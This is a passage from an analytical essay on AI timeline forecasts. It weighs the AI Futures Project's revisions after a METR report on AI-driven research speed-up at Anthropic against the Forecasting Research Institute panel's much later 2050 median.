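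The authors' August model had put the chance of a speed-up of 1.7 or more below 4%, or odds of at least 24 to 1 against. To move from those odds to even odds, a forecaster would need evidence at least 24 times as probable if the speed-up were real as if it were not. The new estimate is unlikely to be such strong evidence, because METR itself would not have been surprised by a total acceleration of 1.3. The update is easier to justify if the authors did not fully trust their model, and Lifland had said in August that he did not.

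Other forecasters also changed their forecasts, though not all of them used a model. Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, calls the METR report a strong reason to expect full automation of AI research sooner, but only a moderate reason to expect progress to keep accelerating after that without more computing power. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There’s No Time*, reports that the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel now expects superintelligence by 2030, but that many people remain sceptical.

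### Reasons for doubt

The redactions are the most obvious problem. METR reports that Anthropic justified them by saying the details could help other developers move faster. Brinsa reports that METR's team was not unanimous about the doubling, and that Anthropic's staff disagreed about how much of it was due to AI. METR's independence and access are good reasons to take its judgment seriously, but outsiders have to decide how far to trust it without seeing the redacted evidence.

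In a May review of an earlier Anthropic risk report, METR (2026) criticised the sample size of a survey on how staff used AI, as well as its coarse questions and their framing. METR also cited its own research on how hard it is to get well-calibrated answers to such questions. The AI Futures Project's uplift method therefore relies partly on staff surveys, a type of evidence that METR had found weak. Controlled trials are biased in the opposite direction, towards understating uplift, because programmers who find AI very useful are less willing to join a trial in which they might have to work without it.

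The evidence also comes largely from one company. Anthropic supplied both uplift surveys and the data for METR's report, and it accounted for much of the growth in revenue. If Anthropic had an unusually good year, all these measures would rise even if the industry as a whole was progressing more slowly. This would matter less for a milestone that only the leading company has to reach, if Anthropic could keep up the pace.

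A final difficulty is that the forecasts assume no deliberate slowdown. The AI Futures Project admitted in August that it had been unclear about this. Its supplementary materials had implied an allowance for non-technical delays, while some of the authors had explicitly assumed there would be none. From then on, all its forecasts assumed that AI would advance as fast as was technically feasible. Part of the difference between forecasts made before and after August could come from this change. The assumption also makes the forecasts harder to check. If companies agreed to the industry-wide pause that the authors called for in November, a missed date in 2027 would not show that the forecast had been wrong.

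### A panel that expects 2050

The best-known group forecast of 2026, from the Forecasting Research Institute, gives a date decades later. The institute surveyed its panel between 20 April and 11 May and published the results in June. It asked about AI that outperforms a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of the economically useful tasks that don't require physical work. The AI must also be commercially available and cost no more than five times as much as human labour.

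The median expert expected this in 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065. The median superforecaster expected it in 2047. These dates are conditional on most of the panel agreeing before 2100 that such AI exists. Both groups gave that an 80% chance. Without that condition, the experts' median would be around 2057, because a 50% overall chance corresponds to the 62.5th percentile of their conditional forecast (50% divided by 80%).

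Part of the gap comes from the different milestones, because AI could replace researchers at one company long before it can do every office job at a reasonable price. But the AI Futures Project also forecast a broader milestone, AI at least as good as the top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. In November, its forecasters gave this a 35–65% chance of arriving before 2028. That AI would have to be more skilled than the panel's, although it would not have to meet the same cost limit, so the different definitions can't fully explain a difference of over 20 years.

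Timing explains some of the rest, since the panel answered six months before METR's report. The panel's forecasts for time horizons already looked slow. The median expert gave a 50% chance that AI would complete eight-hour tasks with 80% reliability by 2030, and the median superforecaster gave the same chance by 2028. On 8 May, METR reported an 80% time horizon of 3 hours and 6 minutes for Mythos Preview. Even if time horizons went back to doubling every seven months, they would reach eight hours by early 2027.

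The panel's forecasts had started to rise slightly. Among people who answered in both 2025 and 2026, experts' average forecast of AI's impact by 2040 rose from 7.86 to 8.06 on a ten-point scale, where 8 stands for a technology as important as electricity. Superforecasters' average rose from 7.50 to 7.89.

The panel's underestimates are a good reason to suspect that its date for the broad milestone is too late. They don't show by how much, because a forecaster can underestimate progress on software tasks and still be right that the last few occupations will take decades.

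### Was the earlier lengthening a mistake?

FutureSearch reports that Kokotajlo and Lifland both moved their timelines later during 2025, then earlier in early 2026 because of Anthropic's rapid progress. Before then, Kokotajlo's median for human-level AI had gone from 2028 in April 2025 to the end of 2029 in August, and to December 2030 by January 2026, according to the AI Futures Project.

The fair test of each revision is whether it fit the evidence available at the time. The change of direction does not by itself show an error, because a forecaster who could predict the direction of the next revision should already have adjusted the forecast.

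The move in August 2025 passes that test. In *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, Ryan Greenblatt (2025) explains that there had been reasonable arguments for very fast progress that year, as companies greatly expanded the training of reasoning models. If progress had been that fast, AI might have had a 50% time horizon of eight hours by then, but GPT-5's was 2 hours 17 minutes. Time horizons were doubling every 135 days or so, faster than the 185 days of 2024, but at that rate eight hours was still eight months away. This was good evidence against the fastest timelines, and much better than the missed SWE-bench target of the same month. Kokotajlo gave his later median after discussing timelines with Greenblatt, and broadly agreed with his reasoning.

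The later dates in the AI Futures Project's December 2025 model are harder to defend in hindsight, because they rested largely on a lower estimate of how much AI would speed up research. METR's November report suggests that the estimate should have gone up instead. But a low estimate was reasonable in December 2025, because METR's only controlled trial by then had found that AI slowed experienced programmers down. The Irish Examiner's *AI expert delays timeline for its possible destruction of humanity* reported the new dates as a delay from 2027 to the early 2030s, which made the change look like an admission of failure.

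The clearer mistake was staying so confident that the speed-up would be small. By August 2026, the group had seen Anthropic's staff report a fourfold uplift, yet its model still assigned a probability of under 4% to the speed-up METR would estimate three months later. Greenblatt, working separately, had expected an even smaller one. Anthropic's public statements did not help them, since its August risk report put the acceleration due to AI at less than a factor of two. Brinsa reports that the central estimate in the private version was just below two, and that METR calculated 1.97 from one of the company's leading indicators. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) concluded that the models Anthropic had on 15 July might already have crossed its early warning threshold. The forecasters published their August update a month after that date,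 without access to the private figures.
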